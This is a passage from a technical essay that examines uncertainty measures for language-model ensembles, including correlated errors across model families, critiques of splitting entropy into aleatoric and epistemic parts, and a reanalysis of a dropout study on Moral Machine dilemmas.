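Their pool contained Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2-7B and the DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In judging whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were truthful, the greedy version of MUSE had an AUROC of 0.58 with all four models, and 0.70 both without the outlier and with just the two Qwen-based models. Here the AUROC is the probability that a truthful answer gets a higher predicted probability than an untruthful one. The initial choice of models therefore made a large difference, even though MUSE is meant to select among them.

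The clinical results were also mixed. MUSE had an AUROC of 0.61 when predicting hospital stays of at least three days, compared with 0.54 for a plain average of the models. The individual models scored between 0.44 and 0.53 when predicting a diagnosis of hyperlipidemia (high blood fats), and the combination scored 0.33. Kruse and colleagues conclude that the method can't make up for the lack of a reliable model.

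MUSE stops when disagreement rises, so low divergence within the subset it chooses is partly a result of the selection. Someone who wants to know how far plausible models disagree about the nurse should calculate mutual information before removing any models.

### Mistakes that families share

Agreement between models from different developers is weaker evidence than it would be if the models made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same answer when both are wrong. A text model from Google and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint mistakes. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so replacing weak ensemble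 members with strong ones may make the remaining mistakes harder to detect through disagreement.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of Colombian law. Models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about 14% of questions, at least one model was right but the majority vote was wrong. Mutual information might have flagged many of these questions, but it wouldn't have shown that the minority was right.

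*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant, so the study is more useful as an example of confident shared errors than as an estimate of how common they are.

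These percentages depend on which questions are in the denominator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses only questions that both models get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all pairs of runs in which at least one model is wrong, and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. They both miss 10 of the same questions, and give the same wrong answer on 8 of those. The first measure gives 80% and the second 27%. The first measure can therefore be high even when the models make many mistakes they don't share, which disagreement can reveal.

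Agreement between models is weaker evidence when their mistakes are correlated. Suppose every model answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two models that agree are right 94% of the time, and five that all agree are right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that on half of the questions, all the models take their answer from a common source that is right 80% of the time, while on the other half they still err independently. Two models that agree are then right 86% of the time, and five that all agree are right 85% of the time. Agreement among five is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two because it is more likely to come from the common source.

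Low mutual information is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when the ensemble members have common sources. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) makes the general point that models with different training and architectures can expose some errors by disagreeing, but that predictions with low disagreement still need checking against labelled data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that even when models within one family were pretrained separately, their disagreement revealed only a small part of their ignorance. Disagreement between models from different developers may reveal more, but the studies of shared errors give no reason to expect it to reveal everything the models don't know.

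Mixing model families can still make a pool more informative. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) compared teams of five agents, each prompted to play a different role. One team used only Qwen3.5-27B, and the other also included Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed team disagreed less often, on 49% of TruthfulQA questions instead of 54%, but the size of its majority better predicted whether the majority answer was right (an AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.80). On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.68. Some of the single-model team's disagreement presumably came from the roles, which included a devil's advocate. The amount of disagreement in a pool is thus a poor measure of how informative the pool is.

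### Counting models or counting families

The pooled verdict and the mutual information also depend on how many models from each family are in the pool. The three models in the earlier example give "permissible" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.43, so the pool leans towards "wrong", and their mutual information is 0.35 bits. If two more models from the first model's family are added and also give 0.9, the average rises to 0.62 and the mutual information to 0.39 bits. The pooled verdict changes to "permissible", although the added models only duplicate the first model's result.

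| Pool | Average for "permissible" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| The same with two more models at 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Ten models at 0.9 and two at 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Three families with equal weight, one at 0.9 and two at 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Two families with equal weight, one at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

With ten models in the first family, mutual information drops to 0.24 bits. It would approach zero if the family kept growing, even though the other two models would disagree with the family as strongly as before. The drop reflects how many models one developer has released, not a reduction in epistemic uncertainty.

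If each family gets equal weight, divided among its members, a family no longer counts more because it has more members. The chain rule then separates disagreement between families from disagreement within them. Suppose the first family's members give 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 instead of 0.9 each. Their average is still 0.9, so disagreement between families remains 0.35 bits, and disagreement within families adds 0.005 bits.

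The analyst must still decide what counts as a family. If the two models at 0.2 also belong to the same family, there are two families instead of three, and the average becomes 0.55, which flips the verdict again. Company names aren't a reliable guide, since the DeepSeek model built on Qwen could belong to either family, and the Google and Writer models failed almost identically despite having no known connection.

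An analyst could group models by how much their errors overlap instead of by family name, so that two models with nearly the same pattern of errors share one weight. But finding errors requires labelled questions. Without labels, the analyst sees only that two models agree, which may be because both are right. Reducing their weight because they agree would penalize competent models for giving correct answers.

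With labels, one can also choose ensemble members for what they add. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* selects models within a limited budget by maximizing the mutual information between the true label and the chosen models' predictions. This quantity measures how much the predictions reveal about the correct answer, unlike mutual information across members. A near copy of a model already in the pool adds little to it, even if the copy is highly accurate. The paper also shows that correlated errors set a minimum for the ensemble's error rate, which helps explain why performance can level off as the pool grows.

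Differences in competence can raise mutual information even when the capable models agree. Suppose two capable models both give "permissible" a probability of 0.95, so their mutual information is zero. Adding a model that can't follow the question and always gives 0.5 raises it to 0.20 bits with equal weights. The increase comes from the new model's incompetence, not from any change in what the capable models know. Weighting by reliability would reduce this effect, but a model's accuracy on factual questions may be a poor guide to its reliability on the nurse's lie, and measuring that reliability directly would require agreed moral verdicts.

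A simpler check, which needs no labels, is to leave out one family at a time and recalculate the average and the mutual information. In the pool of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, leaving out the first model reduces mutual information from 0.35 bits to zero, while leaving out either of the others raises it to 0.40 bits and moves the average to 0.55. The pooled verdict and the amount of disagreement then depend on which developers are included, and a single figure for the full pool would not show this.

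## Do the two terms measure noise and ignorance?

None of the ensembles described so far consists of true draws from a posterior. Even if one did, it would be unclear whether mutual information measures ignorance and expected entropy measures noise. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that neither does.

### Ignorance and conflict

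Their main example is easiest to follow with a bent coin, which certainly has some true chance of heads, θ. Ana knows nothing about the coin and treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. This uniform distribution is a common way to represent complete ignorance. Her average chance of heads is 0.5, so her total entropy is one bit. Her expected entropy is the average height of the entropy arch,

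∫₀¹ H(θ) dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

That leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. On the conventional reading, 72% of Ana's uncertainty is due to noise, although the coin might have two heads and she has no evidence that it is noisy.

Ben knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and he considers both equally likely. His total entropy is also one bit, but all of it is mutual information. Ben has ruled out every value of θ except 0 and 1, so he knows more about the coin than Ana does, yet his mutual information, which is supposed to measure ignorance, is more than three times hers. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

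They support this with a list of properties that good measures should have. Five of the six apply to a measure of ignorance.

| Requirement | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| It is never negative | Meets it |
| It is zero when only one value of θ is plausible | Meets it |
| It is highest when every value of θ is equally plausible | Fails |
| It rises when the plausible values spread out around the same average | Meets it (disputed) |
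| It stays the same when all the plausible values shift by the same amount | Fails |

The last failure is real but can be small. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.039 bits. Shifting the range to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08, which doesn't match the integral). For the range 0.6–1, it is 0.068 bits.

The disputed entry is a mistake in the paper. Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information can break the rule that uncertainty should rise when values spread out around the same average. But the two distributions in their example have different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply to them. When the average stays the same, so does total entropy. Spreading the values lowers expected entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information, which is total entropy minus expected entropy,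 must rise.

This matters because the rule about spreading conflicts with the rule about complete ignorance. If we replace each value of θ in Ana's beliefs with either 1, with probability θ, or 0, we get Ben's beliefs. The average is unchanged at every θ, so this is exactly the kind of spread the rule describes. A measure that always rises with spreading must therefore be higher for Ben than for Ana, but a measure that is highest for complete ignorance can't be. Both rules can hold only in a weaker version, where spreading may leave the measure unchanged and Ana and Ben tie. The 0.28 bits are therefore a poor reason to look for a better formula of the same kind, because we first have to decide whether Ana's state or Ben's is worse.

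### What one more answer would reveal

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues offer a partial defense in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Like Houlsby and colleagues, they interpret mutual information as the expected information gain about the parameters from one answer. Both numbers are right on that reading. Ben would learn everything about his coin from one toss, so he expects to gain a full bit. Ana would learn little, because heads is compatible with every value of θ except zero.

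Ana still has more to learn than Ben. She would gain 1.23 bits of information about θ on average from ten tosses, and more from further tosses, while Ben can never gain more than one bit. Mutual information is low for Ana because removing her ignorance would take many tosses. This suits the original purpose of BALD.

People who call mutual information "epistemic" usually want to know how far the model's entropy would fall with unlimited data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes mutual information as only an estimate of this fall, and one that can be very poor. Ana's entropy starts at one bit, and with unlimited data it would stay there if her coin is fair or fall to zero if it has two heads. Her mutual information of 0.28 bits is the average fall over the coin biases she considers plausible.

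Entropy can even rise in the long run. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.95, but the coin is fair. With unlimited data, the model's entropy would rise from 0.286 bits to one bit. Mutual information can't be negative, so it could never predict such a rise.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply directly to the list of properties by tracing the behavior of mutual information to the logarithmic score, which penalizes a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the outcome. Under this score, a given difference in probability matters more near 0 and 1 than near 0.5, so mutual information should change when a range of values shifts towards 0 or 1. Using squared error instead would give a measure that doesn't depend on where the range lies. This explains why mutual information behaves as it does, which Wimmer and colleagues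 had never disputed, but it doesn't show that mutual information measures ignorance.

In a later paper, *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) suggest that each reading is appropriate in some cases. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In some training sets, they colored the images by group, so that a network could learn the color and ignore the shape. They then tested every ensemble on zeros, which were not in any of the training sets.

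Without the color shortcut, the ensembles' uncertainty about the zeros varied widely from image to image, and members rarely contradicted each other completely. With a strong shortcut, the members were almost certain of different groups on most images, and mutual information came close to its maximum. The zeros were unfamiliar in both cases, but a user who relied on mutual information to detect unfamiliar images would have received a strong warning with the shortcut and a weak one without it.

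Fine-tuned copies that judge lies by different cues, such as the word "deceived" or the listener's relief, might disagree about the nurse in the same way. The experiment doesn't guarantee this, because networks can also all learn the same shortcut and agree. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann acknowledge this possibility. When they used the strongest version of a subtler cue, a single colored pixel, their networks began to agree again later in training.

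### The members' own estimate of the noise

Expected entropy has a different problem, which is that it is only the ensemble's current estimate of the noise. Each member's entropy measures how noisy the answer is if that member is right, and expected entropy is the average of these values. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the true value can be higher or lower than this estimate. Ana's estimate is 0.72 bits, but the true entropy of her coin could be anything from zero to one bit.

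One test of whether expected entropy measures noise used classifiers trained on between 1% and 100% of two image collections. Each classifier was an ensemble of ten networks, either trained separately or sampled from a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution fitted around the weights of one trained network. Adding training images doesn't change how ambiguous the test images are, so a measure of noise should settle at a constant value. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, expected entropy instead started high and fell as the training data increased. With few examples, the individual networks were unsure, and their ignorance was counted as noise.

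Shared ignorance can therefore raise expected entropy, but both terms are low when every member is confident of the same wrong answer. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* criticizes current methods for language models mainly because they miss such errors, and argues that most measure only how consistent a model's answers are.

The guess also depends on how close the members' probabilities are to 0 or 1, which training can change without adding any knowledge of the subject. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, could push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 by rewarding decisive answers, or towards 0.5 by rewarding even-handed ones.

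The earlier four-member ensemble shows how much this could matter. Suppose post-training multiplied every member's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), by the same positive factor. Each member would still favor the verdict it favored before, and the members' ranking by p would not change.

| Change in log-odds | Probabilities of "permissible" | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
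| Halved | 0.75, 0.67, 0.40, 0.33 | 0.904 | 0.092 |
| None | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.699 | 0.294 |
| Doubled | 0.99, 0.94, 0.16, 0.06 | 0.341 | 0.656 |

Total entropy is between 0.993 and 0.996 bits in all three rows, but mutual information is seven times higher in the last row than in the first. On the conventional reading, the halved ensemble's uncertainty comes from noise in the question and the doubled ensemble's from a lack of knowledge, although the two ensembles differ only by a scaling factor.

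Balabanov and Linander's LoRA copies became overconfident with further training while their accuracy barely changed, which is some evidence that sharpness drifts in this way. That was fine-tuning on labelled questions, and training on human preferences may act differently. A researcher could measure the effect by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same moral questions, then checking on questions with known answers which version's probabilities better match its accuracy. Until someone has done this for a given model, its expected entropy on the nurse's lie may depend as much on which kinds of answers the developer preferred as on the lie itself.

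### Other ways to measure disagreement

Several proposals keep the ensemble and change the formula. One is the average over pairs of members mentioned earlier, also called the expected pairwise divergence,

(1/(M(M−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ D(pᵢ‖pⱼ),

which Malinin proposed in 2019. According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2023 analysis by Schweighofer and colleagues found that it had several favorable properties. Gillis and colleagues explain its appeal: the average of the members' predictions may not resemble the prediction of any member, so its entropy can be a poor guide to how far the members are spread out.

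The choice between the pairwise measure and mutual information often matters little. Alamri and colleagues prove that the pairwise measure is about twice the mutual information when the members' distributions are close, so both would rank questions in nearly the same order. The two measures diverge when members confidently disagree.

Another proposal keeps the average and measures variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split that works on one answer at a time. If p is a member's probability for that answer and p̄ is the average over members, then

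p̄(1−p̄) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p.

The first term on the right counts as aleatoric and the second as epistemic.

A more general approach starts from the expected logarithmic loss, which Vashurin and colleagues divided into three terms. Without clarifications, the loss has two terms, H(t) + D(t‖p), where t is the true distribution of answers and p is the prediction. The first term measures noise and the second measures error. Since nobody knows t, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) and later work building on theirs replace it with estimates from the ensemble. According to Alamri and colleagues, different substitutions yield different measures, many of which other researchers had already proposed separately.

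The expected extra loss from using the wrong distribution depends on which distribution is right and which one the user relies on. If one member is right but the user relies on the average, the expected extra loss is the mutual information. If one member is right but the user relies on another, it is the pairwise divergence. If the average is right but the user relies on a single member, it is the average of D(q‖pᵢ), sometimes called reverse mutual information. The table gives all three measures for Ana and Ben.

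| Measure | Ana (any value of θ) | Ben (two heads or two tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.44 bits | Infinite |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.72 bits | Infinite |
| Variance of θ | 0.083 | 0.25 |

All four rank Ben above Ana. The table shows that variance, like mutual information, doesn't peak at complete ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* presents variance as free of this and the other failings that Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information. Variance is indeed unaffected by a shift in location.

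The entropy of the distribution over θ would put Ana first, because it is highest when every value of θ is equally plausible. For a neural network, the equivalent is the entropy of the distribution over its weights. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that this is a poor substitute because many settings of the weights give the same predictions, so the weights can be very uncertain even when the answer to a particular question is settled.

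### Deploying one member or the whole pool

Alamri and colleagues object that listing every substitution leaves open which one to use. They propose to fix the loss and the intended use of the models first, and let the uncertainty terms follow from those choices. Their starting point is *subjective risk*. An ordinary test draws answers from reality and scores the model's probabilities for them. Subjective risk draws answers from the model and scores them by how probable they really are, so it is high when a model gives answers that reality makes unlikely. With the logarithmic score and a randomly chosen member,

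expected subjective risk = D(q‖t) + mutual information + expected entropy,

where q is the average of the members and t is again the truth. The familiar terms reappear, together with a third that measures how far the average is from the truth. Only someone who knows t can compute that third term.

The four members give "permissible" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If the true probability were, say, 0.8, the expected subjective risk would be 1.222 bits, the sum of 0.229 bits of distance from the truth, 0.294 bits of mutual information and 0.699 bits of expected entropy.

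A hospital that will install one of the four models, but hasn't decided which, has a total risk made up of all three terms. The 0.294 bits of disagreement would disappear once the hospital knew which model it would use. A hospital that will install all four and average their answers has the same total risk, but it splits into only two terms, 0.229 bits of distance and 0.993 bits of entropy. This hospital has no uncertainty about which model it will use, so the disagreement becomes part of the entropy, which is aleatoric by convention.

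The same disagreement between members has a third role when the analyst also considers how the pool would vary with different training data. In that calculation it is subtracted, because differences among members help offset each member's sensitivity to its particular training data. Alamri and colleagues conclude that a quantity's algebra alone does not make it epistemic.

The framework usefully makes the intended use explicit, but its total is a bad target for choosing a model. If the true split is 80/20 in favor of "permissible", a model that matches it exactly has a subjective risk of 0.722 bits. A model that always answers "permissible" has a risk of only 0.322 bits, because it never gives the less probable answer. Minimizing the total would therefore favor overconfident models.

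### Can experiments separate the two terms?

For a two-verdict question, the two terms add up to at most one bit, so they can't vary freely. If expected entropy is 0.9 bits, mutual information can't exceed 0.1 bits, however great the ignorance it is meant to measure. The terms can also move together. Both fell when Wimmer and colleagues added training data.

In a second experiment in that paper, Wimmer and colleagues varied the noise by shrinking images of digits. At about three pixels by three, accuracy collapsed. For the ensembles of separately trained networks, expected entropy rose while mutual information stayed very low. The researchers had expected ignorance to rise somewhat too, but the split arguably worked here, because shrinking an image destroys information that no model could recover.

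The results were less favorable when classifiers trained on rectangles had to judge irregular polygons, which were unfamiliar inputs. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all the added uncertainty went into mutual information, but with separately trained networks, both terms rose. The Laplace approximation also gave about five times as much total entropy. How much of the added uncertainty counted as noise therefore depended on how the ensemble members were produced. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann cite two benchmark studies from 2024, by Mucsányi and colleagues and by Fellaji and Pennerath, as further evidence that the entropy split is ineffective in practice.

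The true amount of noise in natural datasets is rarely known, so Wizgall and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that keeps the inputs of real datasets but generates new numerical targets from a known random process. Alamri and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates in this benchmark followed the spread between plausible models but responded only weakly to errors the models shared. Wizgall and colleagues consider this a defect because a better model would remove such errors, while Alamri and colleagues think it is to be expected because they don't count distance from the truth as uncertainty.

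Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant test for language models in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They define epistemic uncertainty as D(t‖q), a measure of the model's error, and examine when mutual information reveals it. They find that this depends on whether the question has exactly one right answer.

If a moral question has a right verdict, high mutual information guarantees a substantial error. Mutual information is never more than total entropy, and when total entropy is high, no verdict has a very high probability, including the right one. With two possible verdicts, 0.9 bits of mutual information imply that the pooled probability of the right verdict is at most about 68%, which means a log loss of at least about 0.55 bits. Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a small error, but the error will usually be small if the ensemble's members are accurate on average.

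The guarantee no longer holds if several answers are right. Suppose two ensemble members are certain of opposite answers, and the true distribution is 50/50. Mutual information is at its maximum, but the average of their predictions has zero error. Conversely, if all members are certain of the same answer and the true distribution is split, mutual information is zero but the average is wrong.

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues used two collections of questions with several correct answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often the facts occur together in data. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, for example, Elsa gets 67% and Anna 33%. Methods that work well on questions with one answer, including ensembles, detected error on these questions little better than chance.

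That result depends partly on the definition of error. A model that always names Elsa gives a correct answer every time, but its error is infinite by this measure because it assigns Anna no probability. The near-chance scores therefore matter less to someone who only wants to avoid false answers.

For the nurse's lie, the guarantee holds if one verdict is right and the other is wrong. An ensemble with high mutual information would then have an average far from the right verdict, whichever that is. But if the right answer is a distribution, such as the share of people who give each verdict, the ensemble's members can disagree just as much while their average is exactly right.

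## What did the trolley-problem study that reports mutual information measure?

Most of the tests described so far used facts, images or classification labels. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) applied the entropy split to moral dilemmas. It reports that mutual information rose and the models' choices moved closer to people's when dropout was switched on in 32 language models. The paper's formula gives the mutual information across scenarios, which measures how much a model's answer depends on the dilemma it is shown. The rise therefore does not show that dropout exposed the models' ignorance about the right verdict, which is how a reader familiar with ensembles might interpret it.

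### The dilemmas and the models

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that the experiment collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people. In one version for language models, the car can continue ahead and kill one woman, or swerve and kill a woman, a girl and a man. The model must choose "Case 1" or "Case 2".

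Kwon and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions: the number of victims, their age, fitness, gender, social status and species, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve. They gave all 9,000 scenarios to each of 32 models. These openly available models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

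The researchers got a verdict distribution by starting each model's reply with the word "Case" and reading the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. These two tokens together had 98.4% of the probability on average, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to one discarded little. Starting the reply this way also made it hard for the models to refuse.

Kwon and colleagues applied dropout to attention, the part of a model that determines how much each token draws on the others. At a rate of 0.1, dropout randomly removes a tenth of the attention weights on each pass. They compared rates of 0.05 and 0.1 with no dropout.

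They measured agreement with people on a separate set of 10,000 scenarios that combined the dimensions at random. Here the models wrote out their answers, at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. From these answers, the researchers estimated a preference weight for each dimension, which is the average change in the probability of being spared when one attribute changes. The human weight for youth, for example, is 0.49, so people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger side than the older one. If hₛ and mₛ are the human and model weights for dimension s, the distance between them is

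√(Σₛ (hₛ − mₛ)²),

and a smaller distance counts as better alignment. The entropy terms and the alignment score therefore come from different scenarios and different ways of answering.

### What changed with dropout

Without dropout, confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Across dimensions, most Gemma models were very confident and the Llama models tended to be less so. The strength of people's preferences varies more between dimensions. They strongly prefer to save the larger group but have only a weak preference about whether the car should swerve.

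Dropout raised total entropy (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹) and mutual information (p = 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰). It had no detectable effect on conditional entropy, the average entropy of a model's answer to a single scenario (p = 1.0). The p-values are corrected for multiple tests, which can raise a value to 1, so p = 1.0 doesn't prove that conditional entropy stayed exactly the same. The tests appear to treat the 288 combinations of model and dimension as separate observations. The nine results from each model are hardly independent, so the tiny p-values probably overstate the evidence.

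Dropout at a rate of 0.1 moved 24 of the 32 models closer to the human preferences and seven further away, and left one unchanged. The table gives the distances for six of the models and the average for all 32.

| Model | No dropout | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.660 | 1.436 | 1.163 |
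| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |
| Average of all 32 | 1.302 | 1.265 | 1.157 |

Most of the improvement came at the higher dropout rate. Kwon and colleagues note that dropout could make the match worse on particular dimensions, such as age and species, even where the total distance fell.

They repeated the comparison with the options labelled A and B instead of Case 1 and Case 2. The improvements largely remained, but their sizes changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reduction in distance shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. For Qwen2.5-3B, they report that it grew from 0.29 to 0.53, but their main results give 0.50 for that model with the original labels. The new labels may therefore have made little difference for Qwen2.5-3B.

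The researchers also asked three people to judge 100 question-and-answer pairs for Qwen3-1.7B, the model with the largest improvement, without telling them which answers came from the version with dropout. The mean squared error between the model and the averaged human choices fell from a high starting point of 0.369 to 0.263. If the choices are coded as 0 and 1, a model that gave every pair an even split would have an error of at most 0.25, because the averaged choices can't be more than 0.5 from the midpoint.

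Models whose mutual information rose more tended to move further towards the human preferences. Changes in total entropy and conditional entropy had no significant association with the change in distance from those preferences. Kwon and colleagues call mutual information a driver of alignment, but a correlation across models can't show that, because dropout might have changed something else that affected both mutual information and alignment.

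### The average runs over scenarios

The meaning of these results depends on what the formula averages. Kwon and colleagues define total entropy as the entropy of the expected answer distribution "across all scenarios". If p(xₙ) is one model's verdict distribution for scenario xₙ, and there are N scenarios, their mutual information is

H((1/N) Σₙ p(xₙ)) − (1/N) Σₙ H(p(xₙ)).

The study uses the ensemble formula with scenarios in place of ensemble members. The result is I(scenario; answer), the average number of bits an answer reveals about which scenario the model was shown. The ensemble quantity is I(answer; parameters | scenario). To compute it, one would vary the parameters while holding each scenario fixed, then average over scenarios.

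Two imaginary models show how different these quantities are. One answers "Case 1" with probability 0.99, regardless of who would die. The other has a 0.99 probability of choosing the case that spares the larger group, and that case is equally likely to be either of the two.

| Model | Average probability of "Case 1" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
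| Always favors "Case 1" | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Always favors the larger group | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Each model has one fixed set of weights, so there are no ensemble members that could disagree, and both models are equally sure of every answer. The mutual information is 0.92 bits for the model whose answers depend on the content of the dilemma and zero for the one whose answers don't. A high value here therefore doesn't indicate ignorance.

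The measure also describes a model together with a collection of scenarios, not a verdict on one case. If the collection contained only the nurse's lie, the mutual information would be zero for any model with fixed weights. The value depends on the mix of scenarios too. If "Case 1" spared the larger group three times out of four, the second model's average would be 0.745 and its mutual information would drop to 0.74 bits, although its behavior would be the same.

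Kwon and colleagues correctly say that their formula measures how much the scenario reduces uncertainty about the decision. The confusion arises because they also mention the mutual information between answers and parameters when they argue that overconfident models are less sensitive to changes in their parameters. Their equations don't compute that quantity. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, and the published version still averages over scenarios.

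The paper's notation leaves some doubt about what is being averaged, because p first means the larger of the two probabilities and later means the probability of an answer. If the entropy terms used the larger probability, both models in the table would have zero mutual information, since their larger probability is always 99%. The later equations use p(y|x), which better fits the ordinary reading, the probability of an answer.

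It matters more whether the answer y means the case number or the group that the model spares. The definition of the output probabilities suggests the case number. If y meant "spares the larger group" and the order were balanced, the two results would be reversed. The model that always favors "Case 1" would spare the larger group half the time and have a mutual information of 0.92 bits, while the model that favors the larger group would score zero. The code that Kwon and colleagues link to should show which coding they used. Under either coding, the average is taken over scenarios.

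### What dropout may have done

If y is the case number, the rise in total entropy means that dropout made the models split their answers more evenly between the two cases overall, at least on average. Dropout may have done this by weakening a position bias, the tendency to favor an option because of its place in the list, but Kwon and colleagues didn't measure position bias.

Such biases are common in this task. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested several models on 50,000 Moral Machine scenarios. One version of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. When the contents of the two cases were swapped, Mistral-7B-Instruct changed which outcome it chose on 78% of the scenarios. That rate would be 0% for a model that chose based only on content and 100% for one that chose based only on position.

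A weaker position bias could produce the pattern that Kwon and colleagues found. Suppose, for example, that a model favors both the larger group and "Case 1". It gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.982 when that case spares the larger group and 0.5 when it spares the smaller one. If the preference for "Case 1" is removed and the preference for the larger group stays the same in log-odds, these probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119.

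| | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position bias | 0.825 | 0.565 | 0.260 |
| Without position bias | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 |

Total entropy and mutual information rise, while conditional entropy hardly changes. The model's answers are more informative about the scenario because the position now interferes less, and the higher total entropy does not reflect a loss of knowledge.

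Position bias could affect the alignment score as well. Kwon and colleagues followed the setup of a 2024 study by Takemoto. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's scenario generator distributed attributes unevenly between the two cases. For example, "Case 1" usually spared the larger group, but also pets over humans and the old over the young. A model that always chose "Case 1" would appear to have all these preferences, or the opposite ones if it always chose "Case 2". Weakening the bias would remove these apparent preferences, some of which are far from human ones.

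It isn't clear whether the 10,000 alignment scenarios have this defect, but one example is consistent with it. In the appendix to their preprint, Kwon and colleagues show that Qwen3-8B without dropout seemed to prefer saving fewer people, which is what a bias towards "Case 2" would produce with the uneven generator. With dropout, it preferred saving more people, and its preferences about fitness, gender and social status became weaker. A real change in how the model weighed the number of victims would produce the same shift towards saving more people.

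Other evidence suggests that position bias isn't the whole explanation. Oh and Demberg found that Llama-3.1-70B chose the two cases almost equally often, answering "Case 1" 46% of the time and "Case 2" 53% of the time. The model had little overall position bias to reduce, yet its distance from the human preferences fell by 22% in the dropout experiment.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also found an improvement from dropout. It compared several ways of bringing models closer to the preferences of people in 20 countries. On Phi-4, dropout reduced a similar distance from 0.454 to 0.403. The researchers' own method presents every dilemma in both orders and combines the results, which removes a constant position bias. If they also did this in the dropout comparison, that bias can't explain the reduction.

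Their paper also suggests a simpler explanation for better alignment scores. They point out that their distance measure rewards less extreme decisions, and that choosing a suitable temperature using the human targets could achieve part of their method's gain. Kwon and colleagues' score can have the same problem. For example, a model with a weight of −0.5 for youth strongly favors the old, and its distance from the human weight of 0.49 is 0.99. If random errors make its choices depend less on age, shrinking its weight to −0.2, the distance falls to 0.69, even though the model still favors the old and has learned nothing about what people prefer.

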